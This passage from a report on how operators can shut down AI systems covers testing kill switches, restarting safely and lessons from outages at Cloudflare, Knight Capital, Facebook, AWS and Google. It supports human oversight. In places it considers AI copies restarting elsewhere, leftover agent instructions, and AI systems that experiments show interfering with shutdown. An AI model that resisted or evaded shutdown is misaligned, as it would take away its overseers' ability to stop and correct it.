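The Rogers outage also cut off hospitals, energy companies, banks and transport services. Some of these customers pay for reserved capacity or priority routes, and if AI normally assigns these, the fixed rules have to preserve them. Rogers said that many of its critical customers had backup links, but an operator shouldn't assume that such links use a different underlying network. It should keep a list of the cells and cables that serve hospitals, ambulance stations and grid control rooms, and check those first after each change.

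The power grid needs particular care because electricity companies use telecommunications to monitor substations and direct repair crews, while masts need electricity. Isolating a region during a power cut could slow the repairs needed to recharge its masts' batteries.

Withdrawing AI from one network can also disrupt others. If AI helps to decide which internet routes an operator announces to neighbouring networks, a careless restoration could misdirect those networks' traffic. Staff should leave the connections to these networks, and the filters on them, unchanged unless they are causing the fault. Before isolating a region, staff should warn the rival operators whose masts will receive its emergency calls. At Rogers, the chief technology officer contacted counterparts at Bell and Telus a little over an hour after the outage began, partly to warn of a possible cyber-attack, but the company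 took almost four hours to notify the companies that deliver 9-1-1 calls.

### A 10,000-cell network at the evening peak

Suppose an operator loses its automated radio controller. The masts, core and out-of-band access still work, and the cells keep their last settings. If the controller had been adjusting each of 10,000 cells every 15 minutes, it was making 40,000 changes an hour. An engineer who needs five minutes to read the measurements, choose a setting and check the result can make 12 changes an hour. Matching that rate by hand would take more than 3,300 engineers, so the operator has to rely on fixed rules and use engineers only for the cells where the rules work badly.

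The following figures are assumptions:

- Staff freeze changes and revoke the controller's access in 15 minutes.
- A script restores 100 cells at a time, taking 30 seconds for each group, with two ten-minute pauses to check trial batches.
- Afterwards 4% of cells need attention, 300 because they are overloaded or drop calls and 100 because the restoration failed.
- Each of those 400 cells takes an engineer 15 minutes.
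- Ten people are on shift, of whom four lead the response, test emergency calls and talk to outside organisations. The other six work on cells.
- Nineteen more engineers arrive after 2 hours and 7 minutes, the time Rogers' staff took to reach their operations centre.

The restoration takes 70 minutes and finishes at 8:25 p.m. The 400 cells then need 100 hours of work. The six engineers on shift complete about four of those hours before the others arrive at 9:07 p.m. The team of 25 finishes just before 1 a.m., well after the peak.

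The order of repairs matters a great deal. If 80 of the cells serve hospitals or places with no overlapping coverage, staff who repair those first will finish them at about 9:45 p.m. Most people near the other 320 can use a neighbouring cell, although their data may be slow. If 20 of the cells also need a visit, and each visit takes three hours including travel, ten field technicians would need six hours.

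The estimate depends heavily on how many cells the fixed rules cannot handle:

| Cells needing attention | Engineer-hours | Time with six engineers | Engineers needed to finish in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100) | 25 | 4 hours | 7 |
| 4% (400) | 100 | 17 hours | 25 |
| 10% (1,000) | 250 | 42 hours | 63 |
| 100% (10,000) | 2,500 | 17 days | 625 |

The last row is roughly what an operator with no usable saved configuration would face. An operator can find out which row applies to it by switching one district to the fallback on an ordinary evening and counting the cells that need intervention.

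If the AI stays off for weeks, the operator also needs enough staff to cover every shift. A desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works perhaps 35 of them. Ten extra desks would need about 50 people. The 20-employee network that Telenor's acting technology chief described could not staff them, so it would need fallback rules that could run for weeks with very little attention.

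## Testing the shutdown and proving it works

Estimates of how long it takes to stop a model or withdraw an AI controller are guesses until an operator carries out the procedure and times it. Testing also finds faults that normal operation hides, such as an expired shutdown password, which sets off no alarm.

### How hidden faults add up

Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves that may sit unused for years. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, measures such a function by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it won't work when someone needs it. If hidden faults appear at a steady rate of *λ* a year, and staff test the function every *τ* years, then

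PFD ≈ *λτ*/2.

*TPK4120* (Vatn, 2022), a summary of university lectures on reliability, derives this approximation. The function works just after a successful test. The chance that a fault has appeared since then rises almost linearly to about *λτ* just before the next test, so the average is about *λτ*/2.

Suppose a shutdown step develops 0.1 hidden faults a year. With yearly tests, its PFD is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, it is about 0.4%. The approximation holds when *λτ* is small (the exact figure for yearly tests is 4.8%). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that PFD is also the share of time the function is not working. Yearly testing therefore leaves the step broken, without anyone knowing, for an average of 18 days a year, and monthly testing for a day and a half.

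At this fault rate, about nine in ten yearly tests find no faults, which makes it tempting to cancel the next one. A company with 25 sites would find two or three faults a year, so it would see the value of testing more easily.

For a shutdown to work, several steps usually have to succeed. Suppose staff have to check the order, find the machines, cancel the credentials, end the jobs and confirm that nothing is still running. If each step is 95% reliable and the steps fail independently, all five succeed only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Testing every step monthly would raise the success rate to about 98%.

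A backup shutdown method helps a great deal, but less if it shares weaknesses with the main one. Suppose a software stop and a circuit breaker each develop an average of one hidden fault every ten years, and either one is enough to stop the AI. If staff test both on the same day each year, Vatn's formula gives a 0.33% chance that neither works. Testing them six months apart reduces this to 0.21% at no extra cost. But if one fault in ten disables both, perhaps because both depend on the same out-of-date list of servers, the chance with same-day testing rises from 0.33% to about 0.8%.

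So far the calculation assumes that a test finds every fault, which few tests do. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a supplier of industrial control systems, gives a formula for tests that miss some. If a test finds a share *C* of the faults, and the rest stay hidden for the equipment's lifetime *L*, then

PFD ≈ *Cλτ*/2 + (1 − *C*)*λL*/2.

Suppose a monthly test that stops one model finds 70% of the faults in a step, and the rest go unfound until the operator replaces the system after ten years. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then about 15%, compared with 0.4% if the monthly test found every fault. If a larger yearly test finds the remaining faults, the PFD falls to about 1.8%. An operator therefore needs several kinds of test, because repeating an easy one more often won't reveal the faults it cannot detect.

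These figures are useful for comparing test plans, but they shouldn't go on a certificate. The rate of 0.1 is an assumption, and an operator should replace it with its own test results. Vatn notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. Faults in an AI shutdown will more often come from changes, such as a software update or staff turnover. Staff should therefore retest after any major change as well as on fixed dates.

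### A ladder of tests

The table sets out six tests, starting with the cheapest. The frequencies are judgements, since no published failure data exist for AI shutdowns.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Risk to customers | Defensible frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Missing systems, old phone numbers, steps assigned to people who have left | Whether any step works | None | Every three months and after major changes |
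| Tabletop exercise | Disputes over who decides, missing authority, steps in the wrong order | Expired logins, real timings | None | Twice a year |
| Test of the order channel | Unanswered phones, failed call-backs, staff who accept a forged order | Whether staff can carry out the order | None | Monthly, at varying hours |
| Stop of one workload | Expired credentials, automatic restarts, copies missing from the list | Faults that appear only at scale | Low | Monthly, with a different type of workload and different staff each time |
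| Stop of one hall or region | Wrong breaker labels, hidden dependencies, overloaded fallback | How staff respond without warning | Moderate | Yearly |
| Unannounced drill, including restart | Real response times, thin night staffing, faults in restarting | How an AI that resists would behave | Moderate to high | Every one to two years |

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imagined emergency. This is useful for questions that can't be settled by testing equipment, such as whether the night manager may disconnect a customer who provides a tenth of the company's revenue. The exercise should include tenants and the cloud provider, because a landlord's staff could easily agree on a plan that depends on someone else's login.

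In the order-channel test, someone from the authority calls at 3 a.m. with a clearly marked test message, and staff ring back on the agreed number. The test covers only part of the exercises in Sobel's new clause 12, because staff receive a direction but don't carry it out. Every few months the caller should pretend to be an official and ask for a shutdown without giving the right codes, to see whether staff refuse.

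Stopping one workload is the first test in the ladder that shuts anything down. For hosted AI, the operator can use its own small model, running on the same scheduler and under the same kind of account as customers' models. Staff stop the model, wait half an hour and check whether it has restarted anywhere. For operational AI, staff might switch off the software that puts mobile cells to sleep in one town and run those cells on fixed rules for an evening.

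Testing a hall or region is harder to arrange, and the test differs between hosted and operational AI. Staff can best practise cutting a hall's power before its first customers move in, or during maintenance that already requires a shutdown. In a hall that is in use, they can stop all the operator's own AI jobs and trace the breakers without opening them. A network operator can withdraw AI from a region while keeping every mast on the air, so it can test on a live network. The test should continue through the evening peak, and staff should make test emergency calls throughout.

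A few people have to know about an unannounced drill in advance. They need a code word that ends the exercise at once, and they should warn the emergency services and the grid's control room. The drill should continue until normal service is back, so that staff also practise restarting. To partly imitate an AI that resists shutdown, the organisers could declare that an intruder holds several administrator accounts and forbid staff to use the usual login system.

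Tests can cause harm. Over a weekend in October 2011, the American stockbroker Knight Capital used test data to rehearse disaster recovery. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Each test plan should therefore include a check that staff have removed everything added for the test.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

A kill switch that has worked many times can still fail when it is applied to something new. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall holds part of each web request in memory for inspection, and the engineers were gradually raising the limit on how much it holds from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025).

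An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch built to disable misbehaving rules quickly. The switch used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds, rather than the gradual rollout.

The engineers sent the command at 8:47 a.m. UTC, and within a minute websites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were returning errors. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 8:50. They reversed the command at 9:11, and service recovered at 9:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

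Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The rule behind the testing tool used "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The kill switch correctly skipped that second set, but later code still tried to read its results and produced an error because there were none. The fault had been in the software for many years. Staff had used the switch successfully before, and this time they followed a well-defined written procedure, but nobody had ever applied the switch to an "execute" rule. Websites on a newer version of the software, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, kept working.

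An AI shutdown could fail in the same way, although no AI was involved here. An operator that has stopped 50 chatbots has learned little about stopping an agent that other programs are waiting for. Each operator should therefore list the types of system it may have to stop and test at least one of each. For hosted AI, the list might include a training run, a public chatbot and an agent with queued tasks. A network operator would list its radio controllers, routing software and fault-handling agents.

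Trying the command on a few servers first would probably have revealed the fault before it did much damage. That delay is easy to accept when the target is a harmless testing tool, but may not be during an attack. Staff should therefore run this trial in advance and keep the fast version of the shutdown for emergencies.

The outage is a poor argument against kill switches. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends them, arguing that every system eventually surprises its engineers, who then need as many ways as possible to change its behaviour while it runs. The outage was short mainly because staff could reverse the command everywhere within a minute, which supports this argument.

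Reaching the controls was a separate problem. An earlier, longer Cloudflare outage, on 18 November 2025, lasted about two hours and ten minutes and followed an automatic update to a machine-learning system that detects bots. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during both outages. In November, some customers also couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had failed.

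The repairs took until May 2026. Cloudflare built backup login routes for 18 key services, and after some exercises with small teams, more than 200 employees practised using the routes on 7 April. The company also gave its bot detector a fallback. If the detector cannot read new data, it keeps using the old data, and if there is none, it lets traffic through unchecked. An operator can test this kind of fallback with little effort by sending a deliberately broken file to a small group of servers.

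### Rehearsing the loss of a whole site

The largest internet companies go further and practise losing whole sites. Google has run company-wide disaster tests every year since 2006, some lasting several days. Netflix, which runs on Amazon's cloud, moves all its traffic out of one Amazon region in an exercise called Chaos Kong. It had already practised this move when part of an Amazon region failed in September 2015, and it lost little service.

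Facebook's "storm" drills take a service, a datacentre or a whole region offline. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all the company's datacentres from one another, causing its worst outage. The drills did not prevent this because Facebook had never rehearsed losing the network that joins the datacentres. But the company credited the drills with helping it restart. Power use at individual datacentres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and engineers had learned from the drills how to bring the load back gradually.

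These exercises show that a company can deliberately take a large site out of service without disaster. Netflix passes its test if the work moves elsewhere and customers can keep watching, but an AI shutdown fails if the dangerous model also moves elsewhere. An operator can run both tests in one exercise by checking that ordinary services resume at another site and that the stopped model does not.

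### Knight Capital and the EU's trading rule

Financial regulators already require companies to keep a means of stopping fast automated systems. Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 show why. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. According to the American market regulator's order against the firm, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software had missed one of the eight servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges, and nobody had checked the work.

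That server still held an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders repeatedly. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

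Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before trading began, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Knight also had no procedure for halting the servers and no guidance on when to disconnect them from the market. Its engineers looked for the cause while the servers kept sending orders. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too.

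Knight had begun reviewing its controls on paper more than a year earlier. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. Later reviews also missed this gap. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rules, but the certificate should have stated that the controls themselves complied. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

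The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel some orders and leave the rest.

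ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, clarifies that a trading firm may combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders, or any part of them, at once. A shutdown duty for datacentres could use the same wording, which sets the required result without prescribing the equipment.

Cancelling orders does not stop an algorithm from sending new ones, just as killing one copy of a model does not prevent a restart. RTS 6 therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm, without causing disorder in the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year as part of their continuity plans. They must also:

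- test that their systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months;
- test periodically that regulators and exchanges can reach the right staff, including outside trading hours;
- record who made and who approved each material software change;
- assess their own compliance every year, have any internal auditors check the report, and correct the faults it identifies.

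RTS 6 also covers brokers that let clients trade directly under the broker's name. The broker must be able to stop a client's orders and must use controls separate from the client's own. A similar rule would suit a cloud provider, whose software already controls its customers' servers. It would suit a colocation company less well, because its tenants' work does not pass through the company's systems.

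In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting when they change a kill switch's logic or retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. It also expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A mobile operator that buys its AI controller from an equipment maker should insist on the same right.

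A serious weakness of the RTS 6 precedent is that it does not expressly require firms to use the kill function in live trading, and its high-volume tests must not affect live systems. This avoids disturbing a market if a test fails, but a test system may lack the old code or forgotten settings that caused trouble at Knight and Cloudflare. A shutdown duty should therefore require at least some tests on live equipment, starting with one workload.

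Self-assessment also has limits. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its financial regulator, the FCA, examined ten firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found that self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that most firms had complete lists of their algorithms. But some had skipped parts of the rule, some had out-of-date policies, and a few lists did not specify who was allowed to operate each algorithm. These firms had been subject to the rule for more than seven years, so a regulator should expect worse from datacentre companies in their first year. The FCA considered review by external auditors good practice, and it ought to be compulsory for a new shutdown duty.

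### The evidence an inspector should ask for

An inspector should treat a signed statement that the shutdown works as a starting point, and ask for records of actual tests.

Timed logs should record when staff received the order, verified it and took the first action, when the last process ended, and when service returned. The inspector needs the original logs, stored where the AI cannot edit them, and a reading from a separate instrument such as a power meter. An average can hide a failed test. If five tests took 22, 25, 31, 34 and 95 minutes, the average is about 41 minutes, but an operator with a one-hour limit would have failed the 95-minute test.

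The records should name the people who carried out each step and give their shift and employer. If the same expert has performed every stop, the tests show very little about whether the operator could shut down on a Sunday night when that person is on holiday. The inspector can choose someone from the current rota and watch them try to stop a test workload.

The operator should also list the faults it found, when it fixed them and when it retested. A long list is not necessarily a bad sign. At the fault rate assumed earlier, an operator that tests five steps at each of ten sites every year should find about five faults a year. If it reports none, its equipment may be excellent, but its tests are more likely to be too easy. Regulators should punish operators for hiding faults or leaving them unfixed. If they punish operators for finding faults, operators will design tests that find nothing.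 The inspector should also ask whether each repair dealt with the wider weakness. After Knight lost $7.5 million to leftover test data, it changed only enough to prevent the same mistake and did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

To prove that the stop did not depend on the AI, staff should disconnect the AI and everything it controls from the tools they will use before carrying out the stop. For operational AI, this means using out-of-band access and showing that the login, the phones and the door locks work without the controller. For hosted AI, staff must not use an assistant that runs on the model they are stopping, which is easy to overlook because many engineers now ask such an assistant to write their commands. The inspector can check the login records and the list of programs running on the engineers' computers during the stop.

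A few successful tests leave a lot of doubt about whether a shutdown works reliably. To show with 95% confidence that it works at least 95% of the time, an operator would need 59 successful tests in a row, which would take 59 years at one test a year. Monthly tests at ten similar sites would provide the same evidence in about six months, if the sites use the same equipment and procedures. A regulator could also pool results from several companies, which would help small operators that will never run 59 tests.

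## How shutdowns and restarts go wrong

A shutdown that has passed 59 tests can still fail in a way none of them covered, and a careless restart can do more damage than the shutdown itself. There is no public record of a government closing a datacentre to stop an AI, so the best evidence comes from the large outages described below. AI caused none of them, but most of the same faults could make an AI shutdown go wrong.

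### Losing access to the controls

Staff can lose control of a system when their repair tools depend on it. On 4 October 2021, a routine command to check spare capacity on the network joining Facebook's datacentres disconnected all of them. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to Facebook (2021). The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook then withdrew automatically because they could no longer reach the datacentres. From outside, the first sign was that Facebook's domain names stopped working, as Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes.

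During the October 2021 outage, Facebook's engineers lost their normal remote access, their out-of-band access and many of their diagnostic tools. They had to travel to the datacentres, which are hard to enter and whose routers are hard to modify even by hand. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021). Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees were locked out of their offices when their digital badges stopped working. Facebook's own account doesn't mention badges and attributes the delay at the datacentres to deliberate security measures, so the badges may have mattered less than the story suggests.

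Facebook considered the trade-off worthwhile, since the same security protects it every day and slows it down only in a rare emergency. That is harder to accept for an AI shutdown, because the AI may go on doing harm while engineers wait to be let in. An operator can prepare for this without weakening its locks by keeping mechanical keys in a sealed box and a printed list of the people whom guards may admit. Facebook's out-of-band access failed along with its main route, so an operator should also check that its own out-of-band access has separate cables, power, address lookup and login.

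### A slow stop and an overloaded restart

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in the software that checks whether each customer request is authorised and within its quota. Engineers had added a feature to this software on 29 May, along with a "red button" to turn it off. According to Google's incident report, which the booking-software company Ventrata copied into *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the faulty part of the new code never ran during the gradual rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields triggered it. The policy reached every region within seconds. The software crashed repeatedly, and customers began to see "503" (service unavailable) errors.

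Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready at about 25 minutes, and they had applied it everywhere by 40. Once the engineers knew which switch they needed, it took them half an hour to use it, even though it already existed. A shutdown plan that allows one minute for this step needs a timed test to support it. Still, some delay can be useful, since Cloudflare's kill switch took effect everywhere within a minute and caused its own outage.

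Most regions then recovered, but in the largest ones so many copies of the software restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google said the software lacked "randomized exponential backoff", which makes each copy wait a random time before trying again and lengthens the possible wait after each failure.

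Suppose 6,000 copies restart at once and the database can serve 100 of them a second. If they all contact it in the first second, demand is 60 times its capacity. Most attempts fail, and if every copy tries again a second later, the overload continues. If each copy instead waits a random time of up to two minutes, about 50 arrive each second, which is half the database's capacity. Google's engineers achieved something similar by hand, limiting how quickly copies could start and sending some reads to other databases.

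Google's public status page also depended on the failed systems, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. In an AI shutdown, customers who hear nothing could undo the stop, because an engineer who sees a model disappear will probably assume it has crashed and restart it somewhere else. The operator therefore needs a website and phone line that will keep working during the shutdown, so it can tell customers that the stop is deliberate.

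### Automation that people have to rescue

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a longer outage on 20 October 2025, described in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025). DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program regularly writes a plan listing the network addresses where customers can reach DynamoDB, and three others independently put the latest plan into effect.

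One of the three programs fell far behind. When it started, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main address, another program had applied a much newer plan. The late program overwrote that plan with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left the database with no addresses and the automation unable to repair it. Customers' programs began failing to connect at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified the problem 50 minutes later and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

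The consequences lasted almost 12 more hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a "lease" on each one, and many leases had expired. The software tried to renew so many that each attempt timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and engineers tried several other fixes before they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m. By 5:28 every server had a lease again, but backlogs elsewhere prolonged the disruption until 2:20 p.m.

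Customers' machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but a server without a lease could not process changes such as shutting down one of the machines on it. Many customers also had trouble signing in to the management console until 1:25 a.m. A company that tried to stop its own model at midnight might have been unable to, even though the model was still running. This is a strong reason to have a second means of stopping, such as disconnecting the network, that doesn't use the cloud provider's ordinary management software.

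The engineers also had to turn off some automation to recover. Automatic health checks kept removing working equipment from service because its network settings had not yet arrived. At 9:36 a.m. they turned off the automatic removal, and the capacity came back. AWS later disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

In a shutdown, the same kind of fault could let a delayed "start" command override a later "stop". Each command should carry a serial number, and the equipment should check that number at the moment it acts. Checking only at the start of the job isn't enough, as the AWS fault showed.

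Automation can also stop staff from correcting its errors. At a datacentre that hosts part of Google's London region, staff had opened the breaker on one of two main electricity feeds for repairs. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the other feed. Google Cloud (2026) explains that the power controller still measured voltage on the far side of the open breaker, so it treated the site as having power and did not start the generators. Staff tried to switch the supply remotely, but the controller blocked the command for the same reason. The batteries ran out within minutes, before staff could finish moving the site to a standby supply.

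A human-operated shutdown needs a manual control that bypasses the controller and its sensors, and staff who can use it quickly. Google now has the site's staff practise the emergency procedure twice a shift.

### Damage when the power returns

When power returns to a whole datacentre at once, every server, fan and pump starts drawing current at the same time. The voltage may also be unstable. Equipment that survived the shutdown can fail at this point, and the first sign is usually that some of it does not turn back on.

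British Airways lost power at a datacentre near Heathrow on 27 May 2017. The airline said the "uncontrolled return of power" caused a surge that took out its IT systems (FlightGlobal). About 75,000 passengers were stranded (Fortune, *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit*, 2017). Willie Walsh, chief executive of the airline's parent company, said that an engineer had disconnected a power supply and that the major damage came when it was reconnected (Weiss and Katz, *British Airways*, 2017). According to an internal e-mail, the shutdown had also bypassed the backup generators and batteries (IBTimes UK, *Staff error blamed for British Airways travel chaos*).

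This evidence is weaker than the cloud companies' detailed reports, because it consists of statements by the airline and a leaked e-mail. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Walsh's version differed somewhat from the e-mail and did not explain why the backup arrangements failed to protect the equipment. But in both versions the reconnection caused the damage, and it is easy to imagine someone who has just opened the wrong breaker rushing to close it again.

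The safeguard is to open the breakers for individual racks before restoring the main supply, check that the voltage is steady, and then close the breakers in groups. Suppose a hall of 200 racks normally draws 10 megawatts, and its equipment briefly draws five times its normal power when it starts. Switching on all the racks together would draw 50 megawatts. If staff switch on ten racks at a time, demand peaks at about 12 megawatts, when the last group starts. A notice beside each breaker should tell anyone who has opened it by mistake to leave it open and call the control room.

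A brief disturbance can lead to a long recovery. Google Cloud (2026) traced an interruption of 14 hours and 55 minutes in the Netherlands that July to a three-millisecond voltage drop, after which a protective breaker tripped and cooling failed.

### No usable backup

On 26 September 2025 a fire started at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for the South Korean government. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room to reduce the risk of fire. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that state auditors found the workers had not fully cut the power to the battery racks. Government websites failed, and a government building in Seoul had to stop accepting mobile entry passes.

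All 709 systems at the site stopped, according to the government AI strategy committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). Staff had restored 693 by 14 November and the rest by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported that only 28 of the 647 systems counted at the time had a standby server elsewhere, and that none of the 96 the fire destroyed had one. Officials also judged that 858 terabytes of civil servants' files would be hard to recover because nobody had backed them up, according to the same newspaper's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

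The centre had no target recovery times for its different classes of system. Staff concentrated on the worst-damaged rooms, and 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (roughly $260 million), including social costs. The centre had estimated 59.7 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

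A deliberate shutdown doesn't burn servers, so an operator should recover from one much faster than from a fire. But if the site stays closed for an investigation, a customer with no standby elsewhere still has no service. Shutting down a site is a realistic option only if its essential services have a working copy at another site and staff have already run them from that copy. Staff also need a list, agreed in advance, of what to restore first.

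### Forged and mistaken orders

An attacker could trigger a shutdown by impersonating a minister, without breaking into the operator's systems. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged official emergency requests, some from the hacked e-mail accounts of police forces. The requests worked because companies are expected to answer quickly when lives may be at risk, and a shutdown order would create the same pressure.

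An attacker can also try many sites. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of persuading any given night shift to shut down and calls 25 sites, the chance that at least one complies is 93% (1 − 0.9²⁵). If ringing back on an agreed number catches 99 of every 100 deceptions, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Often the first sign of a forgery is that the caller gives a reason not to ring back, such as a new number or a claim that there is no time to do so. Staff should never accept a familiar voice as proof, since software can clone voices.

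Ringing back confirms who gave the order, but an order also needs a serial number, an expiry time and the exact name of the system to stop. Otherwise an attacker could reuse a genuine order from last year's exercise. Two officials should have to approve a site shutdown, while one is enough to suspend an account. The authority and the operator also need a second channel, such as satellite phones, because the emergency may have disabled the telephone network. If neither channel works, staff can reasonably take only narrow, easily reversed steps and leave the site's power on, unless they can see the danger themselves.

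Exercises can cause honest mistakes. On 13 January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The drill message included the words "this is not a drill". The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. Exercises for an AI shutdown should use codes that cannot authorise a real one, and the authority should have a cancellation message ready.

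Staff can also apply a correct order too widely. In July 2022, during a heatwave, cooling failed at a datacentre that hosts part of Google's London region. Engineers meant to route internal traffic away from one of the region's three zones but routed it away from all three. They took about six hours to correct this, and until then some customers could not read their stored files, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). A second person should compare the command with the written order before anyone runs it.

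Cancelling a mistaken shutdown doesn't restore service immediately. In the 2022 incident, Google switched off the servers in the affected datacentre for about four hours while technicians repaired the cooling, and most services took another 14 hours to return. In the October 2026 outage, the halls had no power for 80 minutes, but disruption to customers lasted more than six hours.

### An order that reaches the wrong company

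Serving a shutdown order on a landlord who has no access to the model wastes time, and the landlord may cut off the wrong tenant. The first sign of this mistake is that the operator reports a successful shutdown while the model still answers requests.

Long chains of contracts make this more likely. At the Korean datacentre, two companies jointly won the battery contract. One passed its share to a third company, which passed much of the work to two more that were not registered to do it. The operator received a report that outside workers were coming but did not check who employed them. An official can easily lose track in the same way of who controls a model three contracts away.

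Operators should give the authority a register of the landlord, cloud providers and large tenants at each site, with a contact for each who answers at night. Smaller tenants can stay on the cloud provider's own list. The authority should then call every company in the chain at once. If each takes 15 minutes to establish whether it controls the model, calling three at once takes 15 minutes instead of 45. Any company that receives an order it can't carry out should have to say so within a few minutes and name the company that can.

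### Copies that start elsewhere

Cutting off a site can move the AI instead of stopping it. In the October 2026 outage, Google's systems began shifting work to neighbouring zones nine minutes after the servers lost power. One data-processing service sent its new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Customers also could not cancel jobs in the affected zone until the power returned.

The move can also harm other customers. The displaced work used up spare capacity in the neighbouring zones and caused errors and delays there. After a shutdown, an unexplained rise in power use or traffic at a sister site may be the first sign that the model has restarted.

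Staff should therefore turn off automatic transfer for the suspect system before they cut its power, and cancel its jobs while the scheduler can still receive the command. The order should name the model and cover every place where the company runs it, including stray copies like OpenAI's last checkpoint. Work that moves abroad is harder to stop, but the same company often controls the copies in both countries and can stop them with the same login. In experiments, some AI systems have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so staff should confirm the stop with instruments the AI cannot reach.

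### Instructions that outlive the AI

After staff shut down an AI agent, other software can still finish work the agent started. For example, the agent might schedule a change to a network's routers for 3 a.m., when traffic is low. If staff stop the agent the afternoon before, the routers will still change. The agent may also have sent payments that a bank has not yet processed, or asked another company's agent to carry out a task. The first sign of this leftover work is usually a new action, made with valid credentials, after the agent has stopped.

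The number of instructions still waiting when the agent is shut down is roughly the rate at which it issues them multiplied by their average wait. An agent that issues 40 a minute, each waiting 30 minutes on average, leaves about 1,200. If every instruction expires after five minutes, at most 200 can remain.

For operational AI, the operator can set such expiry times and make the equipment check, just before acting, that the AI still has permission. This would also deal with the rules that an AI controller leaves in base stations. Hosted agents are harder to deal with, because many of their instructions go to companies unknown to the datacentre operator. The company running the agent should log every outside action, hold back unsent messages, and have a standard notice ready for the recipients of messages already sent.

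### Essential customers nobody had listed

An operator may know its own customers but not who depends on them. During the June 2025 Google outage, Ventrata told its clients that checkouts and payments were failing. A visitor who couldn't buy a ticket had no contract with Google and probably didn't know Google was involved. A hospital could be in the same position if it buys appointment software from a small company that rents servers in the operator's datacentre.

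Dependence can also cross regions. During the AWS outage, some customers worldwide could not query their Redshift databases, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in northern Virginia. In June 2026, a fire at another company's datacentre in Delhi forced an emergency power shutdown of Google's networking equipment there. Google did not run customers' programs at that site, but connections from Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai were intermittently slow for more than two weeks.

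Backup arrangements can fail for similar reasons. One Google service kept three copies of its data so that it could keep running if any one zone failed. In London, a scheduling error had put two of the three copies in the zone that lost power in October 2026, and the service returned errors for more than seven hours.

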